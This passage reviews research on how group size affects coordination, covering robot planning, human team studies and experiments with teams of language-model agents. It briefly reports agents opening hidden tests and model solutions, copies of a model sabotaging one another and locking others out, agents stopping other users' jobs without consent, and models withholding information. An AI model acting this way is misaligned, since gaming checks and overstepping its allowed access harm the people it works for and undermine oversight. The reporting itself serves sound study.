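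This growth can occur with only two agents. Adding agents causes a separate problem, because A has to consider every combination of models that might describe them. Suppose each of two bays is either free or taken, which gives four physical states, and A considers three possible models of each of the other robots. A depot of 5 robots then has 4 × 3⁴ = 324 combinations of physical state and models, and a depot of 500 has 4 × 3⁴⁹⁹, a number with 239 digits. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) reports that the best earlier method could handle five agents in total unless the problem had special structure to exploit.

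The two kinds of growth also multiply. If A keeps one model of each other robot, and each model contains an inner model of every robot that the modelled robot faces, A alone would hold 16 inner models in the depot of 5 and 249,001 in the depot of 500. That is about as many models as the whole depot needs for plain 1:1 understanding.

Simplifying assumptions can prevent much of this growth. Sonu and colleagues store a separate set of probabilities for each agent, assuming that the agents' models are independent once the physical state is known. In the example above, A would then store 52 numbers for a depot of 5 and 5,992 for a depot of 500. However, A could no longer directly represent correlations, such as two robots obeying the same hidden signal. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other agent plans as though it could see the whole situation, so the time needed to predict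 that agent grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

### Planning for a whole team

A related result concerns teams that plan together in advance. In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, all agents share one goal, but each must act on its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete. Such problems are among the hardest whose proposed solutions a computer could check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

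The proof uses a puzzle about covering a grid with patterned tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position and chooses a tile for it without seeing the other's position. If both agents see the same position, they must choose the same tile, and if their positions are adjacent, their tiles must match. To be sure of succeeding, the agents need a plan that covers the entire grid consistently, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

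This result already holds for two agents, and the problem stays in the same complexity class for any larger fixed number, so the result shows that decentralised planning is difficult but not that it gets harder as groups grow. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied, though it can improve a team's performance. Some of those classes are much easier than the general problem and can be solved in polynomial time.

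The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot can either charge or work, 5 robots have 2⁵ = 32 joint actions and 500 robots have 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. A planner that lists the outcome of each combination cannot handle many more than a few dozen robots. Such a list is not always necessary. Sonu and colleagues planned for more than 1,000 agents in a problem where all that mattered was how many agents of each type took each action.

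### How far better machines move the limit

Machines can remember and communicate far more than people. This raises the limit by an amount that depends on how the load grows with the size of the group. The table shows the effect of 1,000 times more capacity in three versions of the depot. In the first two, every robot changes activity once a minute.

| What uses up the capacity | Growth of the load | Starting capacity | Largest group at first | Largest group with 1,000 times the capacity |
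|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot follows all the others | n − 1 | 60 changes a minute | 61 | 60,001 |
| Robots report every change to each other in private messages over one shared channel | n(n − 1) | 60 messages a minute | 8 | 245 |
| A robot lists every joint action, with two actions per robot | 2ⁿ | 1 million entries | 19 | 29 |

The objection largely holds for simple facts such as positions. If 500 robots had fast radios and broadcast their positions instead of sending private messages, each could keep a nearly current record of where all the others are. The objection fails for calculations that consider every combination of what the others might do, because 1,000 times more capacity would allow for only ten more robots.

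Faster machines may also change activity more often. If the robots did so 1,000 times as often, the gains in the first two rows would disappear. This could matter more for software agents than for delivery robots, since a program can finish one step and start another within seconds.

### Whether an agent needs to know all the others

Premise 4 is weak because most pairs of agents in a large group may have little to do with each other. Johnson and colleagues reject the premise in their account of large groups, writing that no single actor "can or must" keep track of all the group's goals. They expect a good group structure to give actors in key roles the wider understanding that others lack.

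An agent only has to coordinate with the agents whose tasks affect its own or are affected by them. Suppose each robot in the depot of 500 depends directly on ten others, such as those working in its aisle. The depot then needs 5,000 models instead of 249,500. Following the ten takes A 10 seconds of every minute, and if its information is 0.6 seconds old, all ten items are true about 90% of the time. The figures for A would stay the same if the depot grew to 5,000 robots.

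The same pattern appears in organisations that use AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that handles new hires and has to coordinate with agents that grant computer access and set up payroll. It would have little reason to keep track of the agents that answer customers' technical questions. Misunderstandings between agents that do depend on one another can cause serious problems, and Reid and colleagues list wrong assumptions about other agents' knowledge, goals or behaviour as one of six main ways such systems fail.

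Distance often indicates which agents matter. *The age of information in gossip networks* (2013) notes that, in most applications, information about nearby machines is more important than that about distant ones, and suggests summarising information more coarsely the further it travels. With the settings above, the rule for connected cars likewise counts only neighbours within 100 metres.

Sparse dependencies do not remove the problem entirely. A has to know which ten robots it depends on, and these may change whenever it takes a new job. A can also be affected by delays to robots it does not depend on directly. If each robot depends on ten others with no overlap, three steps of dependency would reach 1,000 robots, which is more than the whole depot has. But A does not need to track them all if the ten it depends on directly report any delays that will affect it.

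Shared resources are a harder case because they connect all the robots. Any of the other 499 might take the bay that A needs, so A cannot safely ignore any of them. But A does not need to know them individually, because if 190 of the 200 bays are taken, its chance of finding a free one is the same whichever robots are in them.

Premise 4 comes closest to being true when every agent's contribution is essential, such as when lifting an object takes all 500 robots. Even then, A would need to know only whether each of the others was ready, and a single signal that all were ready would be enough. If any robot might have to hand a parcel to any other at short notice, A would need the recipient's exact position, but it could ask for that at the time of the handover instead of tracking all 499 robots throughout the shift.

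## What group size does to human teams

No agent in a large group can follow all the others, but the group may still work well. Whether it does has to be measured, and researchers have been measuring how well groups of people perform for more than a century.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed in 1972 that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. Potential productivity is the most that the members could achieve with their skills and equipment. Process losses include coordination loss, which comes from poorly coordinated actions, such as two people lifting a table at different moments or writing the same report. They also include effort loss, which psychologists call social loafing, when people try less hard in a group than they would alone. Only coordination loss applies directly to the depot, because a delivery robot does not drive more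 slowly when more robots share the work.

Size can also hurt a group without causing either loss. Steiner called a task conjunctive if every member has to finish it, as on a group hike that ends when the last walker arrives. If one walker in ten is slow, a group of 5 has a 41% chance of including a slow walker, and a group of 50 has a more than 99% chance. The larger group will usually arrive later even if everyone walks as fast as they can and nobody gets lost.

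### Pulling on a rope

The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published the first well-known measurements in 1913. Two people pulling a rope together produced 93% of their combined force when pulling alone. Three people produced 85% and eight produced 49%, so eight people together pulled about as hard as four people separately. Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, since people who pull at slightly different moments waste some of their force, but these figures don't rule out that people also pulled less hard in groups.

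In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the force lost to bad timing from the force lost to reduced effort. In their first experiment, with real groups, two people produced 91% of their combined individual force, three produced 82% and six produced 78%. In the second, each group had only one real participant, who was blindfolded, and the others worked for the experimenters and only pretended to pull. Since nobody else was pulling, any decline had to come from reduced effort. Participants pulled at 90% of their solo force when they believed one other person was pulling and at about 85% when they believed two or more were.

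For groups of six, effort loss would therefore explain about 15 of the 22 percentage points, and coordination loss about 7. This split is rough because the figures come from two separate experiments.

### Mapping typhoon damage

Rope pulling involves no subtasks to divide and no information to share. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues tested a more realistic job. They recruited 258 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to 47 "teams" of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Eighteen people worked alone, and there were four teams each of 8, 16 and 32.

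Every team had one hour to search the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. Members had to find reports of specific damage, such as washed-out bridges, enter each event in a shared table, classify it, locate it on a map and check existing entries. They could open chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. Each member's pay depended on the team's performance and on how long that member was active.

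Mao and colleagues scored each team against a list of 49 verified events. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the team's reported events that were correct) with recall (the share of the 49 events that the team found). Scores rose with person-hours worked. Each extra hour seemed to add less than the one before, but this slowdown was not statistically significant.

People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. Mao and colleagues measured effort by counting each person's actions and weighting each type by how long it took on average. Members of large teams also spent about half as much time classifying events and about 50% more time filtering out irrelevant tweets, each of which can take a single click to remove. They interpret this shift as a new form of social loafing. It might also have a simpler cause, since 49 events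 shared among 32 people leave only one or two each to classify.

But members of larger teams worked together more. The number of people contributing to each event, weighted by effort, was more than twice as high in the largest teams as among solo workers. To find out whether this made up for the lost effort, Mao and colleagues built artificial teams by pooling the reports of up to 18 people who had worked alone. Small artificial teams generally outscored real teams with similar person-hours, but real teams of 16 or more had an average score of 0.535, compared with 0.348 for artificial teams of 16 to 18.

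The artificial teams did worse at this size because their errors accumulated, whereas members of a real team could see and correct one another's entries. Suppose each solo worker reports 7 real events and 3 false ones. Workers often find the same real events, but their mistakes tend to differ. Pooling 8 workers' reports might give 25 real events and 24 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.51. Pooling 16 might give 30 real events and 48 false ones, which lowers the score to 0.47. These numbers are invented, but the artificial teams' scores followed the same pattern, peaking at about eight person-hours.

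The comparison favours the real teams in two ways. First, their average includes teams of 32, while no artificial team had more than 18 members. Even so, the best large team had only 16 members and beat the best average for any size of artificial team. Second, nobody edited the artificial teams' pooled reports, and one editor might have removed many of the errors. The result is therefore stronger evidence for letting people correct shared work than for having them all work as one team.

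Many members of the larger teams complained afterwards that their team was too big to coordinate and would have done better with fewer people, but on this task they were wrong. The largest teams scored about as well as a volunteer organisation that had used 18 to 32 people over 12 hours to map the same tweets in 2012.

### Underestimating the cost of a larger team

People planning a project tend to make the opposite mistake. In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) compared the labour teams needed with the labour people expected them to need. In two experiments, they randomly assigned business students to teams of two or four to assemble a LEGO model. Students outside the teams estimated the labour in person-minutes (four people working for 10 minutes use 40).

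| | Team of two | Team of four |
|---|---|---|
| **50-piece model:** actual labour | 36 person-minutes | 53 person-minutes |
| Outsiders' average estimate | 23 | 30 |
| **188-piece model:** actual labour | 72 person-minutes | 112 person-minutes |
| Outsiders' average estimate | 50 | 47 |

Teams of four finished sooner than teams of two but used about 50% more labour. They took 28 minutes on average to build the larger model, compared with 36 for teams of two. Outsiders underestimated the labour for both team sizes, and by more for teams of four. Students about to build the larger model themselves made the same mistake. When outsiders explained their estimates for that model, 54% mentioned advantages of a larger team and 38% mentioned disadvantages. Those who mentioned advantages tended to underestimate the effect of team size more.

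The extra labour may not all be coordination loss. The times for the larger model would also fit a job with 20 minutes of work that only one person can do at a time and another 33 minutes that the team can split perfectly. The other members would then spend the 20 minutes waiting, however well they coordinated. Two average times are not enough to tell how much of the extra labour came from waiting, mistakes or lower effort.

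Staats and colleagues also studied 1,118 projects at a software company, where the median team had 12 people and the largest had 151. On average, the company slightly overestimated the labour its projects would need. But actual labour rose by about 3.5 percentage points relative to the estimate for every 18 or so additional team members, after adjusting for differences between projects. The company did not assign team sizes at random, and managers may have added people to projects already in trouble. The researchers found a similar pattern when they counted only the people on the team halfway through the project.

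In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks claimed that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers need time to learn the project before they are useful, and each additional person increases the number of pairs who may need to communicate. Suppose five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, which would take them four weeks. Two newcomers join and spend three weeks learning, during which they each take up half of an experienced programmer's time. The team completes 12 person-weeks of work in that time and needs just over another week for the remaining 8, so it finishes slightly later than it would have without them. With 40 person-weeks left, the same newcomers would shorten the work from eight weeks to seven. Brooks's law is therefore mainly about adding people late, and a team that starts with seven members avoids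 some of this delay.

### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source software projects offer a much larger sample, because sites such as GitHub record who changed the code and when. Two groups of researchers used these records and reached opposite conclusions. In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that output grew faster than the number of developers. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) replied that output per developer falls as teams grow.

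| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, mostly with fewer than 50 developers | 58, all with more than 50 developers |
| Who counts as a developer | Anyone who changed the code in the same 5 days | Anyone who changed the code in the last 295 days |
| Measure of output | Number of files changed | Number of characters changed |
| Output per developer when their number doubles | Rises by about 26% | Falls by about 45% |

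The measured fall in output per developer depends heavily on who counts as a developer. Under the 295-day rule, someone who fixed one bug nine months ago and has done nothing since still belongs to the team. When Scholtes and colleagues counted only the developers active that week, output per developer fell by about 22% with each doubling of the team.

The five-day rule has a different weakness. If more people work in the week before a release and each does more, output per developer will rise with the number of developers even if nobody makes anyone else more productive. Sornette and colleagues themselves offer a second explanation that doesn't depend on cooperation making people more productive. A few people write most of the code, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them.

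In a reply to Scholtes and colleagues, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, limited the original claim to at most 30 to 50 people working at once and suggested that the other result may apply to larger projects. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying both methods to both sets of projects. Their results give the number of projects in which output per developer rose with team size:

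| | Method of Sornette and colleagues | Method of Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects chosen by Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 29 of 159 |
| Projects chosen by Scholtes and colleagues | 55 of 58 | 0 of 58 |

The method mattered much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues appear to have dropped periods without a statistically significant relationship between team size and output, which removed many of the weakest relationships. Scholtes and colleagues included the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload a large amount of code written earlier, which makes small teams look very productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected both problems, output per developer still rose in about 85% of projects by the first method and 37% by the second. They did not test how much of the remaining gap came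 from the different time windows.

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) chose 201 projects to cover team sizes from 2 to 1,711 and measured output in several ways. Teams twice as large produced 22% to 30% less per member, which would still mean 40% to 56% more in total. This estimate compares teams whose members edited the code of the same number of colleagues, and did so equally often. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. The study also counts occasional contributors within each 42-week window as full members.

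Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member. Adding the two measures of how developers worked on one another's code raised the share explained to nearly half. Output was lower in teams whose members more often changed other people's code, which suggests that dependencies between people's work matter as well as team size. None of these studies measured how useful the code was, and a one-character security fix can be worth more than a thousand new lines.

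Size causes problems for human teams too, but the loss of one-to-one understanding cannot explain all of them. Four people building one LEGO model used much more labour than two, even though they could easily watch one another. Teams of 16 or 32 strangers mapped typhoon damage well, although most members had little chance to get to know one another. How serious the problems are depends on how easily the task can be divided and whether people can correct one another's work, so a fair comparison between a few people and many robots has to give both groups the same task.

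## What group size does to teams of AI agents

### People and language models in the same game

For AI agents, the closest thing to such a comparison comes from a number-guessing game. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had language models play it in groups of 2 to 17 and compared the results with those of human groups of the same sizes from a 2011 experiment. Each player picks a number without seeing the others' choices, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, all the players get the same feedback, either a direction ("too high") or an exact error ("too high by 25"). They cannot talk to one another and have at most 15 rounds to find the target.

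The table shows the average number of rounds that groups given exact feedback needed, counting an unsolved game as 15 rounds. The models wrote out their reasoning before each guess.

| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

Larger groups were slower at this game, whether they consisted of people or models. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people at every group size and was at least as fast as they were when given only a direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, used all 15 rounds in every game in the largest groups.

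The game gets harder as the group grows because each player has to guess how much of the correction the others will make. Suppose the total is 20 too low. If every player adds 20, the total ends up 20 too high in a group of 2 and 320 too high in a group of 17. Groups of models tended to overcorrect, changing their total by about 1.4 for each unit of error, while groups of people changed theirs by about 0.8.

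Some people kept the same number for a whole game, which made the problem smaller by leaving fewer players to share the correction. The share of players who did this rose from 4% in the smallest groups to 19% in the largest. A player can do this without knowing anything about any other individual, but no model ever did. People also got faster over successive games, while most models did not.

The evidence about large groups is limited because only four of the 18 sessions had ten or more players. The 15-round limit also makes it impossible to tell how badly the slowest groups were doing. All the models are several generations old, so the gap between people and current models may be a different size.

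### What two coding agents get wrong about each other

Agents that can talk to each other still coordinate badly on some tasks, even in pairs. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. Each works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. A merging procedure then combines their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the combined program passes the tests for both features.

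Two GPT-5 agents working as a pair succeeded in 28% of tasks, while a single agent that had to add both features succeeded in 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26% and 47%. The agents had the same skills in both conditions, so most of the difference is probably coordination loss. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because a single agent has nothing to merge and can always see the current state of the program.

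Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find out why they happened:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, such as when one asked which approach to take and got no answer.

Incorrect expectations were therefore the most common cause. Limits on how many others an agent can follow cannot explain them, because each agent had only one partner and had already received the relevant message. The agents had the information needed for 1:1 understanding but did not use it.

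In one failed task, two agents worked on a function that sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages about which lines of the file each would edit, but never confirmed whether the function should treat "CA" and "ca" as the same by default. One agent chose the correct setting, and the other reported the opposite setting to its partner.

This was typical of how the agents used messages. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate, which for GPT-5 was 27.9% with or without it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that the agents were good at agreeing on where to make changes but bad at agreeing on what the changes should do. They also suspect that models have learned to distrust claims they cannot check. Neither agent could see its partner's copy, so if this is right, letting the agents see each other's work might prevent many of these failures.

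### From two agents to four

Khatua and colleagues also ran a small test with larger teams, using 46 tasks from three sets. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each agent in CooperBench gets its own feature to add, so a larger team presumably had more features that all had to work. Success would therefore fall somewhat even if adding agents did not make coordination harder.

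The expected decline in success depends on where the errors come from. If each agent independently gets its own part right with probability p, a team of n succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each pair of agents independently fits its work together with probability q, a team succeeds with probability q raised to the number of pairs, which is 1, 3 and 6 for teams of two, three and four. The table sets p and q separately to match the result for two agents. The last column combines the two kinds of error, with p = 0.89 and q = 0.87 chosen to match the results for two and three agents.

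| Agents | Observed success | Errors by each agent | Errors between each pair | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% | 28% |

Success fell faster than it would if each agent made errors independently, but more slowly than if each pair did. Combining the two kinds of error predicts the result for four agents well. This would mean that larger teams fail more often partly because they contain more pairs, but that most pairs work together successfully. The evidence is weak because each percentage is based on at most 46 tasks. The margins of error are therefore at least 13 points in each direction, and either kind of error alone could still roughly explain the results. Khatua and colleagues do not name the model they used for this test, which took place in January 2026 or earlier.

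A newer and larger test found a much smaller decline. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 897 simulated household tasks for teams of robots, such as taking turns with one knife or passing objects along via a table. Average success was 48.8% with two robots, 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each had about the same success rate at all three team sizes, while the weak InternVL3.5-8B fell from 16.9% with two robots to 7.7% with four.

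In these runs, one copy of the model received every robot's observations and chose all their actions, so the robots did not have to understand one another. The decline reflects the difficulty of planning for more robots at once. Chen and colleagues tested separate decision-makers on 240 of the tasks with four of the models. Success was 48.0% with one planner for the whole team, 39.6% when each robot had its own planner and they shared a message channel, and 36.7% without the channel. Even with messages, splitting the decisions among several agents lowered success by about 8 percentage points, compared with 6 points for going from two robots to four under one planner. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of models and tasks.

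### How the work is divided

A team's size also determines how finely it has to divide the work, which sometimes matters more than the number of agents. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote small programs. In one set of tasks, the program was a chain of calculations, and each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps.

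For a chain of eight steps, teams of two and four each succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, while teams of eight failed in all 10. Every failure had the same cause. The instructions for step 7 were to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for step 8 were to round everything once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and saw both instructions, but in the teams of eight, the steps went to two agents who each saw only one. All ten teams of eight discussed rounding but did not settle it.

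Teams of 16 succeeded in all 20 runs on a 16-step chain, with one agent per step, so size alone was not the problem. Adding agents to the eight-step chain did harm because it put a boundary between agents in a bad place. Each added boundary is another chance for this to happen, but a boundary can be harmless when the agents on both sides have clear instructions.

In the same runs, teams of 16 agents succeeded with little one-to-one contact. On the 16-step chain, teams of 4 sent an average of 21 messages per run, while teams of 8 and 16 each sent 47. Between 8 and 16 agents, messages to individual teammates fell from 35 to 12 per run, and messages to the whole team rose from 12 to 34. In teams of 16, each agent exchanged repeated messages with an average of 0.28 teammates out of 15.

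In another task, Destefanis and Aste split the description of a single function into four parts and divided them among the agents, who had to piece the description together. In a team of eight, four agents received no part and had to ask the others for everything. The average agent in these teams had repeated contact with 5.5 of its 7 teammates. Whether an agent needed to deal with nearly all the others therefore depended on the task, as the argument about sparse dependencies predicts.

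There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Destefanis and Aste used one model and artificial tasks, and two sessions with identical settings sometimes gave very different results, such as 31 messages per run in one and 2 in the other. The agents also opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the model solution in 77, which may have raised some success rates. Destefanis and Aste repeated part of the study with those files out of reach, but they did not repeat the chains.

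Some tasks need hardly any contact between agents. In a search for security flaws, for example, one agent missing a flaw does not spoil another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a search of 15 open-source projects by 45 agents running on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The agents shared a forum where they could divide up the search and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents that could not communicate found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, about a third as many per token.

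Most of this advantage came from the team searching more of each project. The separate agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the team's 266 flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, both methods found a similar number of flaws per token, so coordination did not make the search much more efficient there, nor did it slow down a team of 45. Anthropic did not vary the team's size, so the experiment cannot show whether 90 agents would have found twice as many flaws.

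### Agents that share a budget

Shared resources should be a harder case because they connect every agent to every other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each agent works for a different person. In the main test, 4, 8 or 16 researchers have overnight computing jobs that together need more tokens than the shared budget allows. In one four-person scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, so if nobody stops the less important ones, much of the budget goes to jobs that never finish.

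The study compared a peer-to-peer team, whose members can message each other and have no leader, with a single coordinating agent that handles everyone's requests. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 30% | 12% |
| Team without messages | 7% | 2% |

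Teams scored higher with messages, but still less than half as much as the coordinator. Some of this gap may come from conflicting goals, since a good plan often requires an agent to give up its own user's jobs in favor of another user's.

A smaller share of the agents ever acted on the jobs in teams of 16 than in teams of 4. The share fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents changed much less, from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and from about 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol.

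Inactivity is not necessarily a failure, because any agent could stop any job and one active agent with a good plan would have been enough. The coordinator was such an agent. But larger teams also scored lower, and a statistical analysis linked their lower scores to low participation, late starts and, most strongly, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. This pattern resembles the effort loss that psychologists measure in people, although the analysis cannot show what caused it.

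The comparison between sizes has a serious weakness because each team size was tested on different scenarios (ten with 4 users, eight with 8 and seven with 16). A low score for teams of 16 could partly reflect harder scenarios. The coordinator provides a partial check because it was tested on the same scenarios, and peer-to-peer teams scored below it at both 8 and 16 users. A cleaner test would divide the same jobs, with the same budget, among 4, 8 and 16 agents.

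Adding a leader helped at every size. Paliskara and colleagues gave some Claude teams an extra agent with no jobs of its own, which decided how to spend the budget. In some versions only this leader could change the jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a leader even beat the coordinator in scenarios with 4 and 8 users, but not 16.

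This suggests that the leaderless teams did badly partly because nobody took responsibility for the whole budget. The comparison with the coordinator is not quite fair, because the lead was told to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. Just naming a leader may not be enough either. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in some of their teams that it was the coordinator, without telling the others, and found no reliable improvement.

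In another test, large teams did better than a coordinator once their agents had extra instructions. Between 17 and 52 agents each represented one caller to a fully booked clinic, where urgent patients needed appointments that day. At first, Opus 5 teams handled 70.5% of urgent patients successfully, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then told the teams' agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. For Sonnet 5, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator. The coordinators did not get these instructions, so the result does not show that teams are better in general. But a team of dozens can work well when each agent mostly needs to know about one patient and the calendar.

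In a third test, agents often acted before reading messages they had already been sent. Assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a shared meal or trip, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request beforehand. But the request was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of those runs, because new messages were still waiting for its next turn. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% without the block. This change to the ordering system helped without the agents having to know more about one another.

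### How much depends on the model

Larger experiments show wide differences between models in teams of the same size. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy browser game. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, which the team then had to merge into the main version. Larger teams merged a smaller share of the proposed changes, and the decline was steep for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their 80-agent teams proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

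Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes even in large teams, mainly by avoiding one another's files. The typical agent wrote almost everything in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on the same files as one another.

Avoiding shared files can be sensible for a large team, since it leaves agents fewer dependencies to manage. It works only if the parts still fit together at the end, which the share of merged changes does not measure. All the games were bad. They ran too fast for people and had confusing controls. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the models' poor taste in games, so the experiment shows how well the teams combined their changes but gives little evidence about whether larger teams produced better work.

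Prompts made less difference than the choice of model. Anthropic tried assigning agents roles such as programmer and play tester, and making one agent chief executive, but neither changed the results much.

Models also behaved differently in groups of only three. Anthropic ordered three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. In 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, they eventually agreed on a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. Three agents are few enough for each to understand the other two, so group size cannot explain this failure. The orders were incompatible, and the agents didn't know one another's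 goals at the start.

More capable models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models on a task in which agents could help one another without losing anything themselves and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

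The same study doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20. Total output generally rose, but efficiency per agent fell for every model. It fell from 95% to 30% for GPT-5-mini and from 45% to 18% for o3. The size of the drop depends on the measure. For o3-mini, the efficiency score halved, from 95% to 47%, but output per agent fell by only 9%, because total output rose from about 103 to 187.

In Paliskara and colleagues' budget test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A model can therefore look better at coordination because its agents interfere more often with other people's agents.

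### When several agents do better than one

Researchers have also run experiments on whether to use a team at all. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and three families of models, for 260 combinations in all. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In the other three, they reported to a central agent, talked to each other as equals, or did both. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

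The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. Teams tended to help when a single agent often failed and to do harm when it already succeeded in more than about 45% of cases. Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on two benchmarks, where it correctly predicted a team's effect in 94% of combinations. They regard it as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal law.

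The type of task mattered a great deal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with 180 combinations, reported that teams with a central agent scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. Part of the reason is that agents in a team share a fixed budget and use some of it for messages, so each has less left for its own reasoning.

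Arithmetic may partly explain the threshold. If a single agent succeeds 90% of the time, a perfect team can add only 10 percentage points, while a bad one can lose 90. *PACE* (2026) raises this problem and two others. High and low single-agent scores come from different benchmarks and models, so the kind of task could explain the threshold instead of the score. Where teams do better, the reason may be extra computation rather than communication, unless the single agent had at least as much computation available.

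These experiments compare one agent with several, so they do not show what happens when a team grows from 5 to 500. They also apply only to jobs that one agent could do alone. The depot needs hundreds of robots, however capable each one is, because one robot cannot work in 500 places at once. People who each have their own assistant may also not want a single coordinator to handle everything.

### Groups of a hundred or more

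There is less evidence about very large groups, and the results depend heavily on what counts as success. AgentsNet, a 2025 benchmark, reported near-zero success for networks of 100 agents. It used a model that is now obsolete and gave credit only when the whole network got the answer right. Under that rule, if each agent is independently right 97% of the time, a group of 4 succeeds 89% of the time and a group of 100 only 5% of the time. The score can therefore be near zero even when almost every agent is right.

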